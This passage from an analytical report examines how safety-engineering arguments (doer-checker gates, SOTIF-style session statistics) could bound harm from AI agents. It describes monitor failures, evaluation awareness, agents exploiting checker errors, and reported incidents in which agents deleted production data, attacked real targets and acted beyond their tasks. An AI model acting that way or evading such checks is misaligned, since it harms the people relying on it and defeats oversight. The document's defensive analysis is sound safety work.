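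A gate that checked only for requests to delete whole volumes would miss this command, which deletes files inside one. Adding the command to a list of forbidden ones would not help much, because an agent with an unrestricted command line can delete a file in many other ways. In He and Yu's design, the agent therefore has no command line. It must fill in a form that names the resources it wants to change, the operation (such as "restart" or "prune") and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A separate program, the only one with authority to make changes, carries out the request.

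In software, the no-bypass rule depends largely on credentials, the keys and passwords that a cloud provider accepts. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. A coding agent working in a test environment used a valid credential to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. A gate would have protected that database only if the agent had no access to any credential that could delete it. For the laboratory's agent, engineers can list the equivalent credentials and confirm that only the gate holds them, much as the delivery vehicle's engineers use the wiring diagram.

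A learned monitor can satisfy this premise just as well if it sits at the same gate and no request proceeds until the monitor has judged it, but a monitor that reviews records of finished work does not satisfy it.

People are too slow to check every request. If the agent makes 500 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review, the laboratory needs 17 reviewers working at any time. He and Yu also expect that people who see dozens of harmless requests an hour will start to approve them carelessly. In practice, a program has to choose which requests a person sees, and that program is the only checker for the rest.

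Engineers also have to decide whose actions the safety case covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that make up the system. The argument misses some of the risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too tight, and they have to answer for risks they cannot control if it is too wide. A vehicle has a fairly obvious boundary, but an agent can write a script that runs every night or hand part of its work to another agent. The script and the other agent both belong inside the boundary, so their requests must go through the gate too.

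### Engineers can specify the safety property

The rule about deletion is easy to make exact. Given a list of production resources and a list of operations that can destroy data, the gate blocks any listed operation on any listed resource unless a second person has approved that exact request. A programmer could write this in an afternoon, and a reviewer could check every case.

Most of the work is in defining the two sets correctly. The laboratory needs production data to stay recoverable, so D must include overwriting files, shortening how long the provider keeps backups, and destroying the key to encrypted data. P is safest if it contains everything not explicitly marked as disposable. The agent must not be able to change those marks, because the checker would then rely on measurements supplied by the agent.

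The gate ensures that someone approved the deletion, but not that they were right to approve it. If approvers err at the rate assumed for plant operators in the British guidance, they will approve a tenth of the harmful deletions that the agent proposes, even if the rule is perfectly enforced.

He and Yu are more pessimistic about fixed rules. In another of their examples, an agent tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. They say that a conventional policy engine would confirm that the agent may change firewall settings, but could not detect that the change is out of proportion to the problem. That is true of a rule about permissions, but the laboratory could instead forbid public access to any database. The gate could apply that rule regardless of the agent's reason for asking, though it would also refuse the rare request that made sense.

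No such rule is available for "does not undermine the research". Suppose the agent asks to move an experiment to a slower machine. It may be making good use of scarce hardware or delaying a result that would count against it, and the request is identical in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in which someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, and the model's guard may have no way to tell whether the user is a non-native speaker or a plagiarist.

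The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for the paper bag and the rock also applies here. If the gate's information only weakly separates harmful delays from sensible ones (δ = 0.2), the gate must block at least 79% of the sensible ones to let through at most 1% of the harmful ones. Better records would raise δ, but the laboratory would first have to define which delays count as harmful, and that depends on what the research would otherwise have found.

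Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, find the same vagueness in published work on safety cases for AI. Everyone agrees that a model with a wrongly specified goal is a hazard, but before engineers can choose a checker, they also need to know when it becomes a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm. The researchers ask whether this happens once the model could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only if it is also scheming.

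The laboratory can still enforce parts of the second rule. The gate could let the agent add to result files but never change what they already contain, stop it from editing an experiment's code after a researcher has approved it, and notify two people whenever it cancels a run. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of protection. They think that general constraints around a general-purpose model cannot provide assurance, because the hazards depend on how people use it. They would rather developers built in "hooks" where the makers of each application can attach their own guards.

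Designers can also change the task so that they can specify its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs no sophisticated perception if it runs on its own track. Similarly, the laboratory could leave scheduling to a conventional program, so that the agent could not use scheduling to delay an experiment.

Long argues that engineers who apply safety assurance to a highly capable AI system immediately run into the unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. He seems to be right about the rule on research, since the laboratory would need to know what it means for an agent to work against a purpose, but the rule on deletion needs no theory of agents. How widely his claim applies therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from actions that can be specified in a simple rule. That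 could be most of the danger for an agent that only maintains storage, but it is probably a small part for one that does research.

### The checker is better assured than the agent

The case for the pair depends on the checker being easier to trust than the doer. The deletion gate clearly is easier to trust, because engineers can specify it, review every line and test every combination of operation and resource type. They can therefore reasonably call it possibly perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

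A learned monitor is as hard to verify as the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards contain no AI, and "unassuredly guarded" if they rely on it. They write that it is "difficult to see any basis for assurance beyond diverse redundancy" for one design that uses three language models to classify requests, generate policies and validate them.

He and Yu's tests suggest that redundancy can help a good deal. Their system sends each request to a panel of language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each model can read the relevant records but change nothing. Each one votes, and some roles have a veto. The system carries out the request only if the votes meet a threshold that rises with the possible damage. In tests on 500 invented scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe requests, while the panel approved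 0.3%. The panel's median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

These results come from the system's own designers, who excluded ambiguous scenarios from the safety figures, although a panel is probably most likely to go wrong in those. The sample is also small for such a low rate. Even 500 independent unsafe requests without one wrong approval would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.6%. He and Yu can prove that the gate carries out nothing without the required votes. That proof does not cover the panel's judgement, and they do not claim to prove that a request is safe.

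Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using such monitors in the way nuclear plants use a limitation system. These plants typically have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant drifts out of its normal range, and a shutdown system that the safety claim relies on. The limitation system doesn't have to meet the plant's safety target, but it almost certainly makes shutdowns rarer. A learned panel could do the same for the laboratory by rejecting most bad requests before they reach the gate or a human approver. This works where a simple gate backs up the panel, but the panel has no backup for the rule about research.

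Human reviewers know more about the laboratory than any program does, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. People can also misunderstand the system despite good evidence. At Kegworth in England in 1989, a fan blade broke in an airliner's left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because they knew an earlier version of the aircraft, in which cabin air came from the right side. Several instruments correctly indicated that the left engine was damaged. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died. Similarly, a reviewer who misunderstands what "active" means could approve the deletion of the backups even when the screen shows every relevant fact.

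Governments and AI companies have accepted the general aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is runtime assurance, which is also aviation engineers' name for arrangements like Simplex. Interruptibility, human oversight and least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) are separate principles. According to the report, the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight itself. A developer could therefore adopt runtime assurance as a principle without having an assured checker.

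### The two do not share failures

He and Yu treat the dependence between language models much as Littlewood and Miller treated it between programs. They count how often two models misjudge the same requests and express the result as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each model wrongly approves a share p of unsafe requests, both approve

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

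With p at 18.5%, two models both approve 3.4% of unsafe requests if ρ is 0, 11% if ρ is 0.5, and 18.5% if ρ is 1, in which case the second model adds nothing. He and Yu assume that ρ is high, and may be 1, when two models belong to the same family and no better evidence is available. On this assumption, a developer that monitors an agent with another copy of the same model should claim little or no credit for independence.

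Different models can still fail together because they read the same material. A misleading line in a log could lead both the agent and the monitor to judge a deletion harmless. He and Yu's panel also reads the agent's reasons for its request. Under Wan and colleagues' no-bypass rule, a checker must not rely on unverified information from the doer, so the safety of the panel's decision should not depend on those reasons. The panel has some protection because the trusted part of the system separately gives each model a copy of the relevant settings and measurements.

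The fixed gate has much less in common with the agent, but the two can still fail in the same way. For example, agents sometimes confuse a test system with a production system because the names are similar, and a gate that relied on names would make the same mistake. Engineers can avoid this by having the gate look up each resource's permanent ID in a list that people maintain.

A human approver is independent of the agent only to the extent that they look at something other than the agent's summary. Most people would approve a request that read "Free up space by pruning old backups". If the approval screen listed the files to be deleted and the date of the newest restore point that would remain, they could notice an error. The gate can generate that screen without the agent's help.

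### A safe state is reachable before harm is done

When the gate refuses a request, the cloud stays as it was, which is usually safe. But if the disk keeps filling while the gate refuses every deletion, the database will eventually stop. The fallback must therefore take some action, such as calling an engineer, early enough to prevent this, just as the delivery vehicle must brake while it still has room to stop. If the disk fills at 20 gigabytes an hour and an engineer needs two hours to respond, the call must go out while at least 40 gigabytes are free.

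Training runs have a simpler safe state, because a developer can generally pause them, and a paused model takes no new actions. When OpenAI tightened its security rules in August, it left a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model paused until it could move them to compliant environments, which delayed the work.

A monitor that raises an alarm after the action has to meet a stricter condition. It can prevent the harm only if

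time the harm takes > time to detect + time to decide + time to halt.

Under OpenAI's August targets, a halt can take about 61 minutes from when the monitoring system first flags the activity. The table compares this delay with some harms the laboratory's agent could cause, assuming a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Harm | Time it takes | Effect of a halt after 61 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a storage volume | Seconds | None |
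| Sending out a 10-gigabyte customer database | 80 seconds | None |
| Sending out a terabyte of research data | 2.2 hours | Prevents about half the loss |
| Slowing a series of experiments | Weeks | Prevents nearly all of it, if the monitor notices |

The two rules thus fail for different kinds of harm. Deletion happens too fast for an alarm to stop it, although a gate can block it in advance. Slow damage to research leaves plenty of time to respond to an alarm, but no one has defined what should trigger it. Monitoring after the fact is most useful for slow harm, where it depends on the judgement of a learned monitor or a person.

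Engineers can also delay harm that would otherwise be immediate. When the agent asks to delete data, the gate could hide the data for seven days before erasing it. An alarm an hour after the request would then come early enough to prevent the loss, as would a complaint the next morning from someone whose files had disappeared. The laboratory must pay for a week of extra storage and prevent the agent from shortening the delay. No comparable measure can recover data once it has left the laboratory.

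When a monitor pauses one of OpenAI's long-running sessions, the user decides whether the model may continue. The user is well placed to understand the task, but usually also wants it finished. When the model is working on a production database, OpenAI would do better to give that decision to someone with no stake in the task.

### The guarantee does not need a well-behaved agent

Some AI safety researchers think safety engineering is a poor guide to making AI safe. They argue that engineers mostly struggle with complexity in systems that people designed, whereas a capable AI model might actively work against the people overseeing it.

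The argument can still hold when the doer is adversarial, however. Wan and colleagues' bound holds even for a doer that plans around the checker's errors. If the laboratory's gate is sound and the agent has no way past it, the gate blocks a request to delete production data whether the agent wants to destroy the data or has misread a folder name, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's reasons.

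For most of what an agent does, no one has shown a checker to be sound. He and Yu's panel approved 0.3% of unsafe requests, averaged over the test scenarios. An agent that makes honest mistakes like those in the scenarios might get about three unsafe requests in a thousand past the panel. With selection inflation, an agent that made fifty varied attempts would have a 14% chance of getting at least one past the panel if the panel's errors were independent. An agent that already knew which unsafe requests the panel approves would succeed on the first attempt. The average is therefore not an upper limit on how often an adversarial agent would succeed.

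Fixed rules can have the same defect. Suppose one production volume in a thousand carries the wrong label. A careless agent will rarely touch that volume, but a hostile one could pick it out, so the gate's worst-case error is 1 even though 99.9% of the labels are right. The gate should therefore treat every resource as production unless someone has marked it as disposable. Errors in the records then mostly cause needless refusals.

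Adversarial behaviour weakens the evidence for an unsound checker. Developers measure a monitor's success rate on behaviour they have seen or provoked in tests. Casper and Mindermann call for evaluation and control methods that withstand "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves differently in tests, the monitor's measured success rate may not hold in service. Engineers can establish what a sound gate does without running the agent, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on such tests.

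So a developer with a learned monitor has to argue that the agent is unlikely to exploit the monitor's errors, because it is unwilling or unable to. These trustworthiness and inability arguments, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind make, may be good, but they are about the doer rather than the checker.

### Proposals for a sound checker

Two groups of researchers have proposed checkers that might cover more than a list of forbidden operations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gatekeeper with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that an action meets the specification according to the world model. A small program can check the proof, so it doesn't matter how the AI system found the action or the proof.

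This approach would suit the laboratory's storage, because the cloud provider documents what each operation does and "every production record remains recoverable from at least two places" is a precise specification. The gatekeeper could approve an unfamiliar sequence of operations that a fixed rule would refuse. It still could not prove anything about the research, because the research has no specification.

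Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, given the long-standing doubts about its use even for more modest software. This objection applies less to a gatekeeper, which proves properties of a proposed action rather than of the network. The greater difficulty is the world model, because a proof is only as good as the model it refers to, and nobody has a validated model of how a message will affect the person who reads it. Bloomfield and Rushby also foresee that an AI system may propose designs too original for the checking tools to analyse.

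*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of checker, called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

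A guardrail of this kind could apply a rule stated in ordinary language, so it might be useful for assessing the research. If it had no goals, it would also have no motive to help the agent. But it would still be a learned component, and the claim that it has no goals would also need evidence. It would meet the conditions of Wan and colleagues' theorem only if its estimates were never too low for a harmful action in any situation the agent could bring about.

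Neither approach was settled practice by mid-2026. Casper and Mindermann's report still treats verifying AI systems as a subject for research, along with verifying oversight that developers have handed over to AI.

### Building the checker in from the start

The first premise shows why a checker is hard to add at the end of development. If a laboratory gives an agent broad credentials and an open command line, tests before release may reveal problems, but they will not create a gate. Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI developers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the practice. They say the published arguments mostly concern the moment of deployment, and that developers conclude a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because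 the test flights didn't crash.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published framework gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They reason that if AI developers adopt none of the techniques that made safety cases useful in other industries, the record of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

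OpenAI's September guidelines, published six months after the York paper, address part of this criticism by calling for a safety argument before training continues. But making the argument earlier doesn't make a learned monitor sound, and OpenAI has not reached its goal of full safety cases. It cites the growing complexity of AI models as the obstacle. That complexity matters a great deal because OpenAI's argument rests on alignment and learned monitors, and it would matter less if the argument rested on a sound gate.

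Even in a well-organised process, asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason towards that conclusion. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, notes this risk but also reports that writing safety cases forces researchers to state their assumptions. Clymer says there that writing them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

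Feakins and colleagues recommend ordinary tools against this, including a hazard log, which lists each hazard with the measures taken against it, and a named risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In one of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% of cases to under 1%. They would record the remainder as residual risk. In a doer-checker argument, that improvement would only lower the demand on the checker, so the laboratory would still have to show what happens in the remaining cases.

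In the log for the laboratory's agent, the entry on deletion would list the gate, its tests and the seven-day delay. The entry on delayed experiments would list only a learned monitor and occasional human review. The risk owner would have to accept that risk in writing or stop the agent from scheduling experiments. Brinsa similarly expects legal responsibility to fall on the people who gave an agent its instructions and authority.

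## Can the unknown failures of an AI agent be bounded as SOTIF bounds them?

A developer who uses a learned monitor as the checker cannot claim that the monitor is sound, but may still be able to show that harm is rare. Under SOTIF, carmakers use long records of driving to show this for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. A developer of AI agents could do the same with records of sessions, where a session is everything an agent does in response to one request.

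### SOTIF's terms applied to an agent

Most of the terms carry over to the laboratory's cloud agent:

| SOTIF term | Delivery vehicle | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Mapped routes, dry roads, at most 8 m/s | The tasks, tools and systems the laboratory has approved |
| Functional insufficiency | The scanner covers only one height | The agent tends to keep trying when it should stop |
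| Triggering condition | A ladder sticks out above that height | The agent cannot finish a task within its instructions |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle drives on | The agent acts on a system outside its task |
| Harm | A collision | Someone loses data or money |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines the hazardous behaviour more exactly. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits or controls. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions do not count as control incidents. ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks, so a full safety case needs a separate branch for them.

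The operational design domain is harder to transfer to AI agents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. The same agent may fill in a tax form and repair a database. A carmaker can exclude snow from the domain and test everything that remains, but the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot list what remains after such exclusions. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a sample of sessions is representative.

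An organisation that uses an agent for one job can draw the boundary itself. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling the agent the scope of its task and, where possible, limiting its network access to a list of approved destinations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that boundaries should be stated as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

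### How many sessions it takes

Suppose a developer wants to show that the agent takes a harmful action in at most one session in a million. Let r be the true rate per session and q the share of harmful actions that someone notices. The chance of n independent sessions without a noticed harmful action is

(1 − qr)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qrn).

At 95% confidence, the rule for clean test records gives n = 3/(qr).

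| Share of harmful actions noticed | Sessions needed without a noticed harmful action |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million |
| 80% | 3.75 million |
| 50% | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 million |
| None | No number is enough |

If people start a million sessions a day, the developer can collect 3.75 million in under four days, compared with the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet of 100 cars.

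The comparison makes the agent look better than it should, however. At a million sessions a day, one harmful action per million sessions is one every day. If the developer can tolerate only one a year, the record must cover 3.75 years of use. Extra traffic does not shorten this, because doubling the number of sessions also doubles the opportunities for harm, and so halves the tolerable rate per session. The developer can gather this evidence sooner only by running more test sessions than there are real ones.

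A session is also a poor unit of exposure because sessions vary in length. If the test sessions last ten minutes on average and the danger per hour is constant, a bound of one in a million per session allows a harmful action in about one in 4,900 sessions of 34 hours. The longest run in a set of incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 lasted 34 hours. The danger per hour may well rise during a long session, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.

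Failure rates can look even better when measured per completion (one response from the model). *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of one of Anthropic's model reports, lists unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of monitored completions, or two per million. If a session contains 100 completions, there could still be nearly 200 such transfers per million sessions.

### Failures that nobody notices

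The 80% in the calculation is an assumption. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

A developer can estimate q by giving the monitor examples of harmful actions. If it catches 40 out of 50, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is about 68%, which raises the requirement to 4.4 million sessions. Confidence in the final result may also fall to 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. Real incidents provide far fewer examples. Anthropic found that the classifiers in some of its products would have blocked two of three serious incidents. That result alone supports a lower limit of only about 14%, which would raise the requirement to 22 million sessions.

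The examples must also resemble the harmful actions that occur in use. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of harmful action, and the monitor catches every case of four kinds and none of the fifth, so its detection rate is 80%. If a new version of the agent makes the fifth kind ten times as common, the rate falls to 29%, but the number of alarms stays the same. Good–Turing estimation would not reveal the change either, because it counts only conditions that someone has noticed.

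Reviewers' mistakes after an alarm reduce q further. Anthropic has found that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and reviewers confirm 90% of those, q is 72%. When AISI uses a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, it accordingly treats the counts as lower bounds.

Detection may also get harder over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. A value of q measured on last year's model could therefore be too high for this year's.

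### Tests that the agent may recognise

An AI agent may behave differently during a test because it can read its surroundings for signs of one, whereas a delivery vehicle brakes the same way whether or not engineers are testing it. The December 2026 results behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) show how common it has become for AI systems to suspect a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

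The result removes the simplest reason for treating test sessions as representative, which is that the agent cannot tell them from real use. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may still behave as usual. If the developer counted only the 4% of sessions in which the model showed no sign of considering this, it would need to run about 94 million test sessions to obtain 3.75 million that count. Even those might not be typical, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

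Anthropic has also looked inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

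The calculation depends on how much more likely the agent is to do harm in use than in tests. If it is k times as likely, a clean test record supports a bound k times weaker for real use. If k is 10, 3.75 million clean test sessions would show only that the agent does harm in at most one real session in 100,000. If k is unknown, they would not establish any definite bound for real use.

A model that thinks nothing is real may instead take more risks. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's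 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Test failures therefore count as evidence against an agent, even though passing a test is evidence for it only if it would behave the same way in use.

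Developers can avoid the problem by counting real sessions. An agent may still suspect that a real session is a test, but whatever it does there is its real behaviour. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never fully match actual use, and combines tests with limited, monitored deployment. The drawback is that harmful actions in real sessions can cause real harm. If the true rate were ten harmful actions per million sessions, 3.75 million sessions would contain about 37 before any blocking.

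### New versions and identical copies

A count applies to one version of the agent, including its tools and instructions. Developers can collect sessions quickly, so they could repeat the count for every release, which carmakers can seldom do with road tests. But a cautious developer first gives a new model to few users. If the new model receives 1% of a million daily sessions, collecting 3.75 million sessions takes 375 days. Anthropic's models change faster than that. Mythos 5 was involved in incidents that the company disclosed in July 2026, and its successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, had both appeared by mid-November.

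Evidence from an old version can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but its long-running model often kept trying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in abilities and tendencies with scale as one limitation of its argument.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a condition that triggers a failure in one copy may trigger it in many. In one of the incidents Anthropic analysed, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target. Suppose a developer's 3.75 million sessions consist of 37,500 tasks, each repeated 100 times. If all copies behaved alike on a given task, the record would contain only 37,500 independent observations, enough for a bound of one in 10,000.

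Copies of a model do not always behave alike. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of one AISI evaluation. The repeated runs therefore added some information, but much less than 43 different tasks would have. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models, so using another company's monitor would not guarantee independence.

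Failures can also be correlated in time. Suppose a faulty update to a popular website appears on one day in 1,000 and causes 1,000 harmful actions that day. At a million sessions a day, the average is still one harmful action per million sessions. But a developer who collects the whole record in four days has a 99.6% chance of missing the bad day. To rule out such days at that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would have to watch for about 3,000 days, however many sessions each day contained. As with Waymo's stopped cars, harm that is tolerable once may also not be tolerable when it happens 1,000 times in a day.

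### Unintended actions on real websites

Some field data already exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it disclosed earlier.

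The detailed cases arose in ordinary work, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model kept going when it could not finish the task as given. In SOTIF's terms, persistence was a known functional insufficiency, because OpenAI had described it in July and Anthropic had reported similar recklessness in earlier models. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Ambiguous tasks are therefore a common triggering condition.

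The more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests followed a similar pattern. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the behaviour, but it had never run a test that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. SOTIF researchers call this an unknown combination of known factors. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that its testing still has other gaps.

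No timely alarm alerted Anthropic to these incidents. It searched about 141,000 old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. That search overlooked a set of transcripts, so an incident from January came to light only in August. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the Philadelphia police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting one of the cases in the October report, a false tip sent to them in July.

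After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. How rare the incidents look depends on which sessions one counts:

| Sessions counted | Runs with serious unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search, including training and many kinds of test | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search, of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
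| One AISI cybersecurity evaluation | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

None of these rates applies to ordinary customers, partly because the models in the incidents ran without their usual cyber safeguards. But the table shows how easily a large denominator can hide a dangerous situation. A developer could report the first rate truthfully while the agent failed at a particular task one time in five.

After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This resembles a carmaker restricting a vehicle's operational design domain, except that Anthropic restricted only its own tests, and customers' agents still use the internet. While the restriction lasts, Anthropic's tests are safer but less like real use.

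### Which harms a count can cover

The statistical argument works best for harm that is frequent, visible and limited. If the laboratory's agent sometimes restarts the wrong server, users complain within minutes and engineers can restore the service. The laboratory can measure the failure rate during real work, tolerate a few failures in the process, and check after each update whether the rate has changed.

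For somewhat rarer harm, developers can count control incidents instead, much as carmakers count needless stops rather than injuries. Suppose the laboratory tolerates one serious loss a year and one control incident in 100 leads to such a loss. It can then tolerate 100 incidents a year. With 80% detection, two weeks without a noticed incident would be enough. But developers need separate evidence for the factor of 100, which would no longer hold if the agent gained access to more valuable systems.

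SOTIF's approach cannot practically bound the rate of catastrophic harm from an AI agent. To show with 95% confidence that an agent in steady use causes at most one catastrophe per century, a developer would need 375 years of real use without detecting one, even if it could detect 80% of them. Simulated sessions could provide the exposure sooner, but only if the agent behaved in them as it does in real use. Multiplying the rate of smaller incidents by the share that become catastrophic would also give an estimate, but nobody has the records needed to estimate that share.

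The calculation fails for hidden harm, even when the harm is frequent. If the agent delays experiments in ways that look like sensible scheduling, q may be close to zero. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that misalignment which appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. For hidden harm, a developer needs a different argument, such as that the agent no longer has control over scheduling.

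### What governments propose

On 12 October 2026, AISI set out the practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI observes that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, which now emerge during development as well as after release. It proposes to work out new technical practices and controls with developers and other governments. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to make them mandatory.

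The American guidance from the same month, which is also voluntary, addresses some of the missing numbers. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, validate their monitors, and create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Developers who did all three would have a better idea of what they were counting and how much of it they were missing.

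Outsiders also need the reports to check a developer's count. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. For example, California officials said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

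SOTIF also requires an acceptance criterion before testing begins. The British parliamentary committee lists ten gaps in regulation, the first of which is defining the harms and acceptable risks. Until someone sets such a criterion for agents, a developer with 3.75 million clean sessions cannot judge whether one harmful action in a million is rare enough.
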